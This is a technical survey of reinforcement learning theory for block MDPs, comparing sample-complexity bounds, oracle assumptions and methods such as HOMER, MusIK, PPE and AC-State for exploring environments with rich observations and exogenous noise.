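Mhammedi and colleagues list the bounds of the main algorithms. The table below evaluates them for ten latent states per level, four actions, 20 levels, ε = 0.1 and the million-weight network, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. L stands for log|Φ|. For HOMER, η_min is 0.1. For Rep-UCB, L_M is the logarithm of the size of its class of observation models. Setting L_M equal to L favors Rep-UCB, because a model that generates images usually needs more weights than one that classifies them.

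| Algorithm | Bound on the number of episodes | Extra value assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | A²H³S³L / ε² | none | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| HOMER | AHS⁶(S²A³ + L) / min(ε², η_min³) | η_min = 0.1 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rep-UCB | A²H⁵S⁴(L + L_M) / ε² | L_M = L | 2 × 10²¹ |
| MusIK, policy cover | A²H⁴S¹⁰(AS³ + L) / ε² | none | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| MusIK, near-optimal policy | 4A²H⁸S¹²(AS³ + L) / ε² | none | 4 × 10³³ |
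| BRIEE | A¹⁴H⁹S⁸L / ε⁴ | none | 3 × 10³⁹ |

At a thousand episodes per second, the smallest of these numbers would take nine million years.

The second MusIK row, which is not in the published comparison, accounts for the finer cover that planning requires. At these values, the finer tolerance multiplies the number of samples required by 6.4 × 10⁷.

Two other rows differ from the original theorems. Jiang and colleagues' bound for OLIVE has one fewer factor of S and one fewer of A, which makes it 40 times smaller than the table's. The table's figure for HOMER is lower than the theorem's because the published comparison leaves out the episodes used for policy search. By Misra and colleagues' theorem, these come to about 10²⁰ at these values, nearly a hundred times the figure in the table. With η_min at 0.01 instead of 0.1, HOMER's figure in the table rises a thousandfold.

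The way a paper counts states matters even more. MusIK's theorem counts the states of all levels together, so S is 200 instead of 10, and the bound for the cover alone rises from 6 × 10²⁵ to about 10³⁹.

The simplest brute-force method to compare with these numbers is importance sampling, described in Li's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. The agent takes random actions in every episode. To estimate a policy's value, it adds up the rewards from the episodes in which its actions happened to match the policy's choices, multiplies the sum by A^H and divides by the total number of episodes. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, this takes on the order of A^H·log|Π|/ε² episodes for a policy class Π.

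With four actions and 20 levels, A^H is about 10¹² and the bound is 2 × 10²¹ episodes, about the same as Rep-UCB's and far below those of MusIK and BRIEE. Allowing a reward of 1 at every step, as Mhammedi and colleagues do, multiplies the bound by 400, but it is still below MusIK's bound for a near-optimal policy. With the other values unchanged, MusIK's bound becomes smaller only at about 39 levels. The polynomial bounds matter because of how they grow with H, but at moderate horizons they don't show that the algorithms are better than random play.

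### What the experiments used

Experiments need far fewer episodes than the bounds require. On the diabolical combination lock, Mhammedi and colleagues tried budgets of 60,000 to 75,000 episodes for 25 levels, 250,000 to 450,000 for 50 levels, and 1 to 1.3 million for 100 levels. These budgets grew roughly with the square of the number of levels, while the bound for the cover grows at least as fast as the fourth power.

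The decoder class in these runs was also tiny. The linear decoders had one weight for each pair of state and input coordinate (3 × 128 = 384), so log|Φ| is about 8,500. Even with that value, S = 3 and ε = 0.1, MusIK's bound for the cover on the 100-level lock is about 5 × 10²⁰ episodes, roughly 10¹⁴ times the number used in the experiment. Part of the gap comes from the shortcut that skipped most of the fits. The rest comes from worst-case analysis, since the proof has to cover much harder environments than the lock.

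The runs also suggest that counting weights overstates how many episodes are needed. At each level, the implementation trained networks with about 80,000 weights to predict the agent's action, using at most 13,000 episodes. If the required sample size were proportional to the number of bits in the model, this training would have needed more than a million episodes per level.

### Measures for infinite classes

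The logarithm of a class's size is a crude measure of its richness. Storing a network's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 halves log|Φ| and nearly halves most of the figures in the table, but it hardly changes what the network can compute. If the weights are real numbers, the class is infinite and the bounds as written give no guarantee. Mhammedi and colleagues assume a finite class only for simplicity. They call the extension to infinite classes straightforward because their proof uses standard statistical arguments.

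When there are two labels, the classical replacement for log|Φ| is the VC dimension, the largest number m of observations that the class can label in all 2^m possible ways. The infinite class of rules "label 1 if the brightness exceeds c" has VC dimension 1, because a single image can get either label, but no such rule labels the brighter of two images 0 and the darker one 1. For a finite class, the VC dimension is at most log₂|Φ|, since 2^m labellings need at least 2^m functions. Li recalls that a class with two labels is learnable from examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

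A decoder usually has more than two labels, and the Natarajan dimension covers this case. It is the size of the largest set of observations for which we can fix two different labels per observation and, whichever of the two we pick for each one, some function in the class produces the labels we picked. For the linear decoders of the 100-level lock it is at most 384, the number of weights. This replaces the 8,500 above and is about 22 times smaller.

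This doesn't help much with large networks, whose VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. Rademacher complexity can be much smaller because it depends on the data as well as the class. For functions π with values +1 and −1, it is the average of

max_π (1/m)·Σ σ_i·π(x_i)

over random samples x_1, …, x_m and random signs σ_i. It measures how well the class can fit pure noise on the observations that actually occur. A network with a million weights can score low if the images are simple. In reinforcement learning, however, the distribution of the images depends on the policies that collect them, and these depend on the decoders learned at earlier levels. A bound of this kind therefore has to hold for every distribution that exploration might produce.

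All these measures replace log|Φ| but still assume realizability, i.e. that the class contains the true decoder. If it doesn't, a smaller complexity measure only means that the learner settles on a wrong decoder after fewer samples.

### Clustering without a decoder class

Some environments have a finite number n of observations that recur often enough for the learner to assign each one to a latent state without a decoder class. *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (Jedra, Lee and colleagues, 2022) derives how much data this takes. In its model, the transition probabilities are the same at every step, and the agent plays m episodes of H steps, choosing actions uniformly at random. The agent has to recover which observations come from the same latent state.

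Jedra and colleagues' assumptions remove the exploration problem. The number of states and the transition probabilities stay fixed as n grows, each state has a fixed share of the observations, and the first observation of an episode is uniformly random. Within a block, each observation is at most κ times as common as any other, where κ is a constant. The same constant limits how much the transition probabilities can differ, so whatever the agent does, each latent state comes next with probability at least 1/(κS). The combination lock violates this condition because its dead state never leads back to a live one. They also discuss a weaker condition, which requires that the agent can get from every state to every other and that the process does not cycle with a fixed period.

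They prove a lower bound on the expected number of misclassified observations, which is roughly

n·exp(−(mH/n)·I).

The ratio mH/n is the average number of times an observation appears in the data. The number I measures how easily an observation's state can be inferred from the data. Jedra and colleagues define it by moving one observation into another state's block and measuring how strong the evidence would be for the original environment over the altered one. If n is a million and I is 1, at least about 6,700 observations are still in the wrong block after an average of five appearances each. Reducing that number below one takes about 14 appearances each, or 14 million steps in total. In general, sorting every observation correctly takes more than n·log n/I steps. Choosing the actions adaptively changes I but not the form of the bound.

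If I is zero for some observation, no amount of data is enough to identify its latent state. This happens exactly when that state is kinematically inseparable from another state, in the sense of Misra and colleagues.

The proof covers only algorithms that still do better than chance on every observation after a small change to the environment. This excludes algorithms that ignore the data, such as one that always outputs the same blocks and happens to be right for one environment. Van Vuren and colleagues removed this restriction by constructing a family of environments in which any algorithm that violates it does badly on at least one.

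Jedra and colleagues' algorithm comes close to the lower bound in two steps:

1. It builds tables of transition counts between observations. Apart from noise, two observations from the same state have proportional rows, because they have the same transition probabilities. A spectral decomposition filters out much of the noise, and a clustering routine (K-medians) then groups the rows into rough blocks.
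2. It estimates the transition probabilities between the rough blocks. It then moves each observation to the block that makes its own recorded transitions most likely, and repeats.

The second step works with little data per observation because it pools the counts. An observation that appears 14 times has at most 14 non-zero entries in a row with a million columns, but with ten blocks and four actions, those 14 transitions fall into 40 cells.

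### When block structure saves a factor n

Jedra and colleagues then ask how many steps it takes to find a policy whose average reward per step is within ε of the best. If the same data must work for every possible reward function, the learner needs at least on the order of n/ε² steps, compared with n²/ε² for an MDP without block structure. A factor of n remains because the reward may depend on the observation itself, so the learner has to estimate how often each observation occurs. For a single reward function, the learner needs on the order of n·log(1/ε) + 1/ε² steps, compared with n/ε² without block structure.

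Their algorithm matches both lower bounds up to logarithmic factors if the environment satisfies the regularity assumptions, I is positive, and ε shrinks as n grows. The last condition matters most for a single reward. If ε stays fixed, both requirements are proportional to n and the blocks save little. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the structured requirement is about 56,000 steps and the unstructured one is 100 million, ignoring constants and factors of S, A and H.

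The regret result of van Vuren and colleagues builds on this algorithm. Their agent first acts at random, for slightly more than nA·max(S³, log n) steps, and sorts the observations into blocks. It then switches to an optimistic strategy whose exploration bonuses use the pooled counts. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret after T steps is at most of order

H·√(SAT) + n·(S³A + SH³).

An earlier bound had n²SA in place of the second term. For S = 10, A = 4 and H = 20, the new bound is smaller once n exceeds about 2,100. But sorting observations into blocks still adds a lot to the bound, because the second term is 84,000 per observation. With a million observations, the new bound falls below the √(nT) regret of a learner that ignores the blocks only after about 10¹⁶ steps, again ignoring constants.

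Camera images never recur, so clustering can't help with them, and the learner needs a function class to generalise from images it has seen to new ones. However, Jedra and colleagues and van Vuren and colleagues both point out that the guarantees for an unrestricted function class are no better than those for methods that ignore the blocks.

### Learning policies without a decoder class

Li's thesis drops the decoder class even though observations may never recur. In this problem, which Li calls agnostic policy learning, the learner receives only a class Π of policies and must find one nearly as good as the best in Π, which may be far from optimal. Without further structure, any algorithm needs at least on the order of min(A^H, |Π|, |X|·A)/ε² samples in the worst case, where |X| is the number of observations and the bound contains |Π| rather than log |Π|.

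One might hope that a few hidden states would make the problem easier. Li shows that they don't, even with more access to the environment than an ordinary agent has:

- With a local simulator, which can put the environment back into any situation the agent has already met, there are block MDPs in which every algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in H.
- With exploratory resets, which let the agent start at any level from a distribution that covers the hidden states well, sample-efficient learning is also impossible in general.
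- With both kinds of access, Li's algorithm PLHR (Policy Learning for Hybrid Resets) learns block MDPs with a polynomial number of samples.

The number of samples PLHR needs depends on how well the reset distribution covers the environment. Pushforward concentrability measures this coverage. It is the largest ratio between the probability that some observation and action lead to a next observation x′ and the probability that a reset starts at x′. In a block MDP, the emission probability of x′ cancels from this ratio, so if resets start in each of the S latent states at a level equally often, the ratio is at most S, however many observations there are.

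Exploratory resets replace a policy cover, and the local simulator lets the agent return to the same observation and try different actions. PCID, HOMER and MusIK use neither and instead assume that Φ contains the true decoder. PLHR suits software environments that can save and restore their state, provided that someone can also supply the reset distribution, but few physical systems allow either.

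### Does learning the decoder change the scaling?

Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more optimistic summary. Steier writes that a block MDP with a good decoder reduces to an ordinary MDP on the latent states, and that learning the decoder adds a multiplicative factor without changing the fundamental scaling. The survey's bound for block MDPs is a polynomial in H and the number of latent states, multiplied by A/ε², with no term for the decoder class.

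Steier's formula is correct for the number of observations. It is also correct for accuracy in the case of OLIVE, Rep-UCB and MusIK, whose bounds grow as 1/ε², like those for ordinary MDPs, but BRIEE's bound grows as 1/ε⁴. HOMER's bound depends on η_min, which is missing from the formula, and only HOMER's row in the table has a single factor of A in front of log|Φ|.

Omitting log|Φ| is more serious. With a known decoder and the values used in the table, the ordinary rate of SAH³/ε² gives about 3.2 × 10⁷ episodes, or nine hours at a thousand episodes per second. OLIVE's figure is about nine billion times larger. A factor of 400 comes from the extra powers of S and A, and the remaining factor of 22 million is log|Φ|. Some increase of this kind is unavoidable, at least for the class of all decoders on n observations, to which van Vuren and colleagues' lower bound on regret applies.

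It is less clear that log|Φ| has to multiply 1/ε². In the bounds for OLIVE, Rep-UCB, BRIEE and MusIK, it multiplies 1/ε² or worse, so the samples attributed to the decoder grow at least a hundredfold when ε shrinks tenfold. In Jedra and colleagues' result for a single reward, the number of samples needed to find the blocks is added to the 1/ε² term and grows only with log(1/ε). PCID's bound for deterministic transitions is also additive, with log|G| in one term and 1/ε² in the other. Both results assume that different states are clearly distinguishable and not hard to reach. Without those conditions, a decoder accurate enough for ε = 0.1 may miss a rare state that matters at ε = 0.001.

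## What the decoder class costs in computation

The sample bounds grow with log|Φ|, where Φ is the decoder class, but a learner that checks candidate decoders one at a time needs time proportional to |Φ|. Even the 2^32,000 linear decoders for ten-by-ten images are far too many to try. Polynomial running times are known only in special cases, such as when Φ is small or consists of shallow decision trees.

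### Handing the search to a supervised learner

Most theorists therefore assume that a supervised learner can do the search. They call this learner an oracle, a routine that solves a stated prediction problem over Φ. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each oracle call counts as taking only the time needed to write down the data. They justify the assumption by pointing out that gradient descent on neural networks often finds a good fit in practice, although no theorem guarantees that it will.

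The strength of the computational assumption depends on the oracle. PCID needs a regression on single observations, MusIK a maximum-likelihood fit on pairs, and HOMER a regression on pairs plus a classifier over policies. BRIEE needs a min-max search, which is harder both in theory and in practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, object that almost every new algorithm for block MDPs uses its own oracles, which makes the algorithms hard to compare. They ask whether there is a minimal oracle that is both sufficient and necessary for exploration, meaning that any exploration algorithm could be used to build it.

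### Predicting from one observation or two

The two main candidates are regression problems. In one-context regression ("context" is another word for observation), the data are pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1 and depends on x only through its latent state:

E[y | x] = f(φ⋆(x)).

The learner knows neither f nor φ⋆, and must return a function whose mean squared distance from f(φ⋆(x)) is at most ε. For example, x could be an image from level 10 of a combination lock, and y could indicate whether the agent earned the reward by following a fixed policy from there. With unlimited computing time, the learner can achieve error of order (S + log|Φ|)/n from n samples.

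In two-context regression, the data are triples (x₁, x₂, y) with

E[y | x₁, x₂] = f(φ⋆(x₁), φ⋆(x₂)).

HOMER's classifier solves a problem of this kind. For a fixed action, x₁ and x₂ are the observations before and after it, and y is the label for whether the transition is real or shuffled.

In both problems, the learner may return any function it can compute quickly, not only a decoder from Φ followed by a table. Finding a function of that form is NP-hard for many classes. Allowing other functions makes the assumption weaker, but the oracle may then not supply the decoder that a latent model needs.

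### Why exploring can be harder than predicting

Exploration is at least as hard as one-context regression, because we can use an exploration algorithm to solve the regression. For each pair (x, y), we simulate a two-step episode in which the agent sees x, chooses a number a between 0 and 1 as its action, and moves to a "win" state with probability 1 − (a − y)². The policy that wins most often chooses the average of y given x, which is the regression function.

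Golowich and colleagues show that the converse fails under a cryptographic assumption about learning parities with noise. In that problem, the task is to find a secret subset of n positions from samples. Each sample is a random n-bit string and an extra bit that indicates whether the string has an odd number of 1s in the secret positions. The extra bit is wrong with probability ½ − δ. Checking all 2ⁿ possible secrets takes only about n/δ² samples, so the difficulty is in the computing time.

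The warm-up example is a block MDP with two states, 0 and 1, and two steps. The first state is random. One action keeps the state and the other switches it. An observation of state b contains an encryption of b and a noisy parity sample with b added to its parity bit (modulo 2). Anyone with the secret can decrypt b, so the observation is decodable. The class Φ contains one decoder per secret, and log|Φ| is only about 0.7n.

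In regression, the learner has labels. Adding a label to the extra bit cancels b and leaves an ordinary parity sample. If the label agrees with b with probability ½ + ε, the new sample is right with probability ½ + 2δε, because adding two bits that are right with probabilities ½ + δ₁ and ½ + δ₂ gives a bit that is right with probability ½ + 2δ₁δ₂.

In exploration, the agent has no labels, only two observations per episode and the action between them. It knows from the action how the two states are related, so it can add the observations to cancel the unknown state. But the sum combines two very noisy bits, so the edge is only 2δ². With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the edge is 0.0002 in regression and 0.000002 in exploration, so exploration needs 10,000 times as many samples to detect it.

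An agent that explores well must overcome this extra noise. To reach state 0 nearly every time, a policy has to switch in state 1 and stay in state 0, so its actions reveal the state. We can then recover the secret by regression, using those actions as labels.

If exploration were always about as easy as regression, an algorithm for parities with edge δ would therefore yield an algorithm for parities with edge about δ². Repeating the step would take the edge from 0.1 to 0.01, then to 10⁻⁴, then to 10⁻⁸, with a modest increase in computation each time. Golowich and colleagues assume that no algorithm can solve parities with an edge of 2^(−n/log log n) in time polynomial in 1/δ. The best known algorithm takes longer than that, but repeated squaring would produce one that runs within it, contradicting the assumption.

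### What the separation covers

In the warm-up, random actions already reach each state half the time, which counts as a cover under the looser definitions. The full proof uses a longer environment, in which each state contains a fresh random bit and a count of the earlier bits that the agent guessed correctly with its actions. An agent that can decode its observations guesses every bit correctly, while random guessing does so with probability 2^−(H−1). Any two fixed sequences of actions produce the same distribution over states, so the agent learns nothing by comparing what follows different actions.

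That comparison does help in a combination lock, because different actions at the first level lead to different states and the agent can use its own action as a label. One-context regression is therefore enough to explore any block MDP with deterministic transitions. It is also enough when H = 1 or when someone supplies data that already cover every state. The locks in the experiments on PCID, HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK all have such labels at the first level, so they do not test the hard case.

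The theorem is that, for any constant C, there is a family of block MDPs in which finding a cover takes more than (HAS·log|Φ|)^C times as long as solving the regression to accuracy 1/(HAS)^C. In the formal version, exploration needs either more time or more samples. Golowich and colleagues point out that the obstacle is still computational, since a polynomial number of samples is enough if computing time is unlimited.

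The result has several limits:

- It concerns a particular family of block MDPs. The regression is easy only on realizable data, meaning observations that some MDP in the family could produce, with labels that depend on that MDP's own latent states. Golowich and colleagues consider this fair because an agent's data would normally look like this.
- It covers only reward-free exploration. The horizon is (log n)^{1/3}, which is below 3 even for a secret of a million bits, so an agent with a single reward function can succeed by trying random actions.
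- Both problems are very hard in this family and the gap is relatively small. Exploration might still never take more than the square of the time that regression takes.

A second theorem covers learning with rewards, under the standard assumption that strong ciphers exist. The environment encrypts its observations, so any labels an efficient algorithm computes are unrelated to the latent state, and the regression oracle can only return a constant. Any algorithm that relies on this oracle needs exponential time or an exponentially accurate oracle. The theorem shows that no general method can reduce learning in block MDPs to one-context regression, but not that exploration is harder than prediction, because regression without the oracle is also intractable here.

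### Two-context regression is enough

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, show that two-context regression is a minimal oracle for reward-free exploration. Their algorithm, PCE, is a simplified HOMER. To extend a cover from level h to level h + 1, it takes these steps:

1. For each action, PCE collects real and shuffled transitions and fits a function that predicts which are real. HOMER forces the new observation through one of N labels, but PCE lets the regression use any function.
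2. It draws a set of test observations from level h. It treats two observations at level h + 1 as alike if the fitted function gives them nearly the same values for every test observation and action.
3. It goes through a sample of observations from level h + 1 and keeps each one that is unlike those already kept. Each kept observation defines a reward, which is 1 for observations just like it and falls to 0 as they become less alike.
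4. It trains a policy for each reward with PSDP, using regression to estimate the value of each action, so it doesn't need HOMER's classifier over policies.

PCE doesn't assume a minimum reachability. It repeats its procedure SH times and collects half the data in each round with policies from earlier rounds, so a state that one round discovers will appear in the data for the next. The proof also sets aside very rare states by truncation, as MusIK's does. PCE still needs S as an input. It returns a cover of at most H²S² policies, and for each state s, at least one of them reaches s with probability at least η(s) − ε.

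The number of episodes is polynomial, but the exponents are very large. The allowed error in PCE's regressions contains the factor (ε/(4 + HS))^64. For ε = 0.1, H = 20 levels and S = 10 states, this factor is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. The theorem is useful for comparing oracles, but nobody could run the algorithm with these settings.

### Why no weaker oracle will do

For the converse, Rohatgi and Foster use an exploration algorithm to solve two-context regression. Given a triple (x₁, x₂, y), they show the agent x₁ and let it choose a number a between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − (a − y)², the next observation is x₂. Otherwise the agent moves to a "miss" state.

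To reach a latent state s as often as possible, the agent must predict y from x₁, assuming that x₂ comes from s. Suppose y is 1 with probability 0.8 in that case. Choosing 0.8 leads to x₂ 84 per cent of the time, and choosing 0.5 does so only 75 per cent. A cover contains a good policy for every s, so it also contains a good predictor for every possible state of x₂.

The learner doesn't know which state x₂ comes from, so it has to find out which predictor to use. It runs a one-context regression for each policy to estimate the policy's squared error from x₂ alone, then uses the policy with the lowest estimate.

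The proof assumes that Φ includes two extra states that every decoder recognises, one of which is the "miss" state. It also requires a cover that reaches each state with probability within ε of the maximum. Rohatgi and Foster leave open whether a weaker oracle would suffice for a looser cover, such as MusIK's, or for learning with a single reward.

### Going back to an earlier observation

One-context regression is enough if the agent can return to any observation it has already seen and try another action. Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm for this setting, PCR, keeps a set of test observations from level h. It repeatedly resets to a random one, takes a random action and records the next observation x′. For each test observation xᵢ and action a, it then predicts from x′ alone whether x′ came from that pair. The best prediction is

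T(s′ | φ⋆(xᵢ), a) / Σ T(s′ | φ⋆(xⱼ), a′),

where s′ is the latent state of x′ and the sum runs over all test observations xⱼ and actions a′. This is PCID's backward vector with test observations in place of decoded states, so errors in an earlier decoder can't affect it. The remaining steps are the same as PCE's.

The warm-up example shows why resets help. If the agent keeps returning to the same first observation, the starting state never changes, so one action always leads to state 0 and the other to state 1. The action is then a perfect label for the next state. Without resets, the starting state is random and the action alone gives no information about the next state.

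The oracle may be slightly stronger than necessary, because Rohatgi and Foster prove only that a version with noise-free labels is required. Resets also have to be combined with assumptions about the decoder class, since a local simulator alone was not enough in Li's agnostic setting.

Block structure also matters for computation. Rohatgi and Foster study a wider class of environments, in which the next observation still depends only on the current latent state and the action, but the emission probabilities no longer cancel. Exploration in this class is intractable under a standard cryptographic assumption, with or without resets. This holds even with two latent states and linear decoders, for which regression takes polynomial time.

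### Work in 2026

More recent papers mostly study low-rank MDPs, a broader class in which the transition probabilities factor through a small number of dimensions d. In *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) count the regressions that other oracles require. The best method they know for planning in a learned low-rank model takes H regressions with errors of order ε²/A^{2H}. With A = 4 actions and H = 20 levels, A^{2H} is about 10²⁴. Their algorithm evaluates its current policy and improves it gradually, which takes at most H − 1 regressions per round with errors of order ε²/H².

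It needs on the order of H⁵d³A²·log|Θ|/ε² episodes, where Θ is a class of complete models of the environment. This is a factor of d better than earlier bounds. But like Rep-UCB, it needs a class that contains the true model of the observations, so it doesn't establish what is possible with a decoder class alone. Planning in a Block MDP also takes little computation once the learner has a decoder, because it is a table calculation over S latent states.

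*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) treats the number of oracle calls as a separate measure of efficiency, because frequent calls can make an algorithm impractical. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) still assumes a maximum-likelihood oracle. None of these papers settles the questions that Rohatgi and Foster left open.

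### Trusting a neural network to do the regression

Steier distinguishes linear classes, for which the oracle needs little computation and is reliable, from neural networks, for which the oracle is gradient descent on a loss that may have many poor solutions. If the environment is a simulator that can save and restore its state, someone who trusts gradient descent to predict labels from images has reason to use PCR. Without resets, the network also has to learn from pairs of observations. That is a separate and possibly harder problem, so good results on labelled images are only weak evidence that gradient descent will solve it.

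A failed fit can also be hard to notice. Suppose a label agrees with a hidden binary state 60 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor has a mean squared error of 0.24, and a network that has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 everywhere has an error of 0.25. If the label were pure noise, 0.25 would be the best possible error, so test data alone can't show whether the network failed or there was nothing to learn. If the network failed and this label was the only signal separating two states, the algorithm merges them.

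## Observations that contain changing but irrelevant detail

The bounds so far grow with the number of latent states, and a block MDP's latent state must include everything that persists from one observation to the next. If a robot's camera sees passing traffic, for example, the latent state has to include the traffic, because a car's position in one frame predicts its position in the next. Suppose the robot can stand in ten places and sees 20 windows whose lights go on and off regardless of what it does. The lights have 2^20 combinations, about a million, so there are about ten million latent states instead of ten. The first term of HOMER's bound grows with the eighth power of the number of latent states, so it rises by a factor of about 10^48.

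### The exogenous block MDP

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, split the latent state into a pair (s, ξ). The controllable state s takes S values, and the exogenous state ξ can take any number. The two parts start independently and evolve separately:

T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ).

Each observation still reveals both parts. Actions never affect ξ, and ξ never affects s. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of cars on the far side of a freeway divider, which satisfy the second condition. A car that could hit the robot violates that condition, so its position belongs in s even though the robot can't control the car.

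If the exogenous part does matter to the agent, learning about it requires samples. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) study a related model and prove that the leading term of the regret must grow with the number of exogenous states.

If the traffic doesn't matter, one policy per controllable state is enough for a policy cover. However the robot reacts to the traffic, it reaches s with probability at most η(s), so it reaches the pair (s, ξ) with probability at most η(s) times the probability of ξ. A policy that ignores the traffic and reaches s with probability η(s) achieves this maximum for every ξ.

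### Why the earlier objectives fail

HOMER's classifier relies on the ratio between the probability of x′ after x and a and its overall probability in the data. If the data-collecting policies ignore the noise, this ratio is now

[T(s′ | s, a) / ρ(s′)] · [T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ) / ρ(ξ′)].

When the noise is drawn fresh at each step, the second factor is always 1. But if a window is lit half the time and its light switches with probability 0.1 per step, the factor is 1.8 when the light stays the same and 0.2 when it changes. The light then helps the classifier tell real transitions from shuffled ones, so HOMER needs separate labels for lit and dark windows.

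Autoencoders encode irrelevant detail, such as the changing view through a window, because they have to reconstruct it. One-step inverse models ignore this detail, but Efroni and colleagues show that they can give different controllable states the same representation, even if every episode starts in the same state. Bisimulation treats all states as equivalent until the agent finds a reward.

OLIVE's sample bound can also become too large to be useful. It limits the number of rounds by the dimension of the vectors d^π, and policies that react to the noise can spread these vectors over all the pairs (s, ξ). Efroni and colleagues show that the Bellman rank can therefore grow with the number of exogenous states. In 2021, no sample-efficient method was known for the general problem, even with unlimited computation.

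### Predictive Path Elimination

Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), simplifies the deterministic version of PCID. It explores with paths, which are fixed sequences of actions. For each level h, it:

1. Extends every path it kept for level h − 1 by every action, which gives at most SA candidates.
2. Runs randomly chosen candidates and records which path led to each observation at level h.
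3. Trains a classifier to predict the path from the observation.
4. Compares the predicted probabilities of each pair of paths. If they differ by at most 0.625/n on average over the data, where n is the number of candidates, it drops one of the two.

Since the paths are equally likely, the best prediction for path v is the probability that v leads to the state s that produced x, divided by the sum of this probability over all candidate paths. The noise ξ cancels because its distribution at level h does not depend on the path the agent followed. It would not cancel if the agent turned left whenever it saw a bus, since the bus would then be evidence of the route taken.

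Suppose paths 1 and 2 lead to the kitchen and path 3 leads to the hall. The ideal predictions are (½, ½, 0) in the kitchen and (0, 0, 1) in the hall. The predictions for paths 1 and 2 are always equal, so PPE drops one of those paths. The predictions for paths 1 and 3 differ by ½ in the kitchen, where two thirds of the episodes end, and by 1 in the hall. The average difference is ⅔, well above the threshold of about 0.21, so PPE keeps path 3.

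PPE's theorem assumes that the controllable transitions are nearly deterministic. For every state and action, the absolute differences between the true next-state probabilities and those of a deterministic table must sum to at most η, where η ≤ 1/(4SH). (This η is unrelated to η_min.) The starting-state distribution must be equally close to deterministic. With S = 10 states and H = 20 levels, an action can lead to a state other than its usual one with probability at most 1/1,600.

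If the classifier class F also contains the best classifier for every set of candidate paths, PPE needs on the order of S²A²H·log(|F|SAH/δ) episodes. For the values in the earlier table of bounds and a network with a million weights, that is about 7 × 10¹¹ episodes, ignoring constants. The smallest figure in that table was OLIVE's 3 × 10¹⁷, though OLIVE allows fully random transitions.

The cover reaches each state with probability within ηH of the maximum, and more data does not shrink this gap. At the largest η allowed, slips could take the robot into a failure state in over 1 per cent of 20-step episodes, and the cover could still miss that state. That is more than a hundred times a permitted failure rate of one in ten thousand.

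Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a combination lock with added noise bits that each flip with probability 0.1 per step. In the median of five runs, PPE reached half the optimal reward on locks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 levels. HOMER, a one-step inverse model and a bisimulation method failed on all four locks within 500,000 episodes. PPO with random network distillation solved only the two shortest.

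In a 7 × 7 grid world with five drifting ellipses drawn over the image, PPE no longer merged paths that led to different states once it had 200,000 episodes per level. With 500,000, it still failed to merge 56 redundant pairs of paths in about 200,000 comparisons, though this kind of mistake only wastes samples.

### Predicting the first action of a longer route

PPE needs every episode to start in nearly the same controllable state, which is impractical for most robots. AC-State, the algorithm of Lamb and colleagues, learns from a single continuous trajectory. It picks a time t and a gap k between 1 and K at random, and trains a classifier to predict the action a_t from the decoded observations at t and t + k. Among the decoders with the lowest loss, it chooses one with the fewest distinct latent states. In practice, a bottleneck in the network approximates this selection.

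A decoder that copies the whole image would also achieve the lowest loss, so the rule about labels is needed to remove the noise. If the data-collecting policy ignores the noise, the best prediction depends only on the two controllable states, and extra labels for the traffic do not improve it. But merging controllable states should make some prediction worse. For example, if reaching one state in two steps requires going left first and reaching another requires going right first, the classifier has to tell them apart. MusIK, published a year later, separates states in a similar way, but in block MDPs without exogenous noise.

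Lamb and colleagues proved that no decoder that groups observations more coarsely than the true one can achieve the lowest loss. The proof assumes unlimited data, a finite number of controllable states, deterministic transitions, a data-collecting policy that covers everything, and a path of at most D steps between any two states. They point out that the last assumption excludes irreversible damage. It therefore excludes many of the failures a verifier would want to check.

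In the AC-State experiments, a robot arm moved between nine positions while a television, flashing lights and people changed the background. AC-State recovered the positions exactly from 14,000 samples collected over six hours. A one-step inverse model merged three distant positions, as the theory predicts.

In another test, the agent's maze appeared beside eight copies in which other agents moved at random. AC-State found the controlled agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples. When a third of the actions sent the agent back to its starting corner, exploration using the learned states covered the whole maze in 25,000 samples, while random exploration reached at most a quarter of it.

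### Counterexamples and a repair

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found a gap in the proof for AC-State. In an example with four states, one action in state a starts the loop a → b → c → a and the other starts the loop a → d → a. In the other states, both actions do the same thing. The agent can get from any state to any other in at most three steps, so according to the proof AC-State should work with K = 3.

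Only the action taken in a is predictable. Starting from a, the agent is in b or d after one step, in c or a after two, and in a, b or d after three. No gap of up to three steps allows both c and d as endpoints, so AC-State can give them the same label. With a gap of four steps, the agent may end in either c or d, depending on its first action, so the decoder has to separate them.

The merged model looks correct because c and d both lead to a and every label has one fixed successor for each action. If d were a failure state and c a safe one, merging them would be a mistake, but it would not be visible in the transition table.

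Levine and colleagues prove that a gap of up to 2D² + D steps (21 for D = 3) is enough to separate any two states that some common starting point can reach in the same number of steps. They also construct environments where a limit below about D²/2 steps is not enough.

If the controllable states are periodic, no gap is long enough. For example, if a robot on a chessboard changes square colour with every move, it can never reach both a black square and a white one from the same start in the same number of steps. Levine and colleagues' repaired algorithm, ACDF, therefore also trains a model to predict the next label from the current label and action. They prove that its minimisers are correct, again assuming unlimited data.

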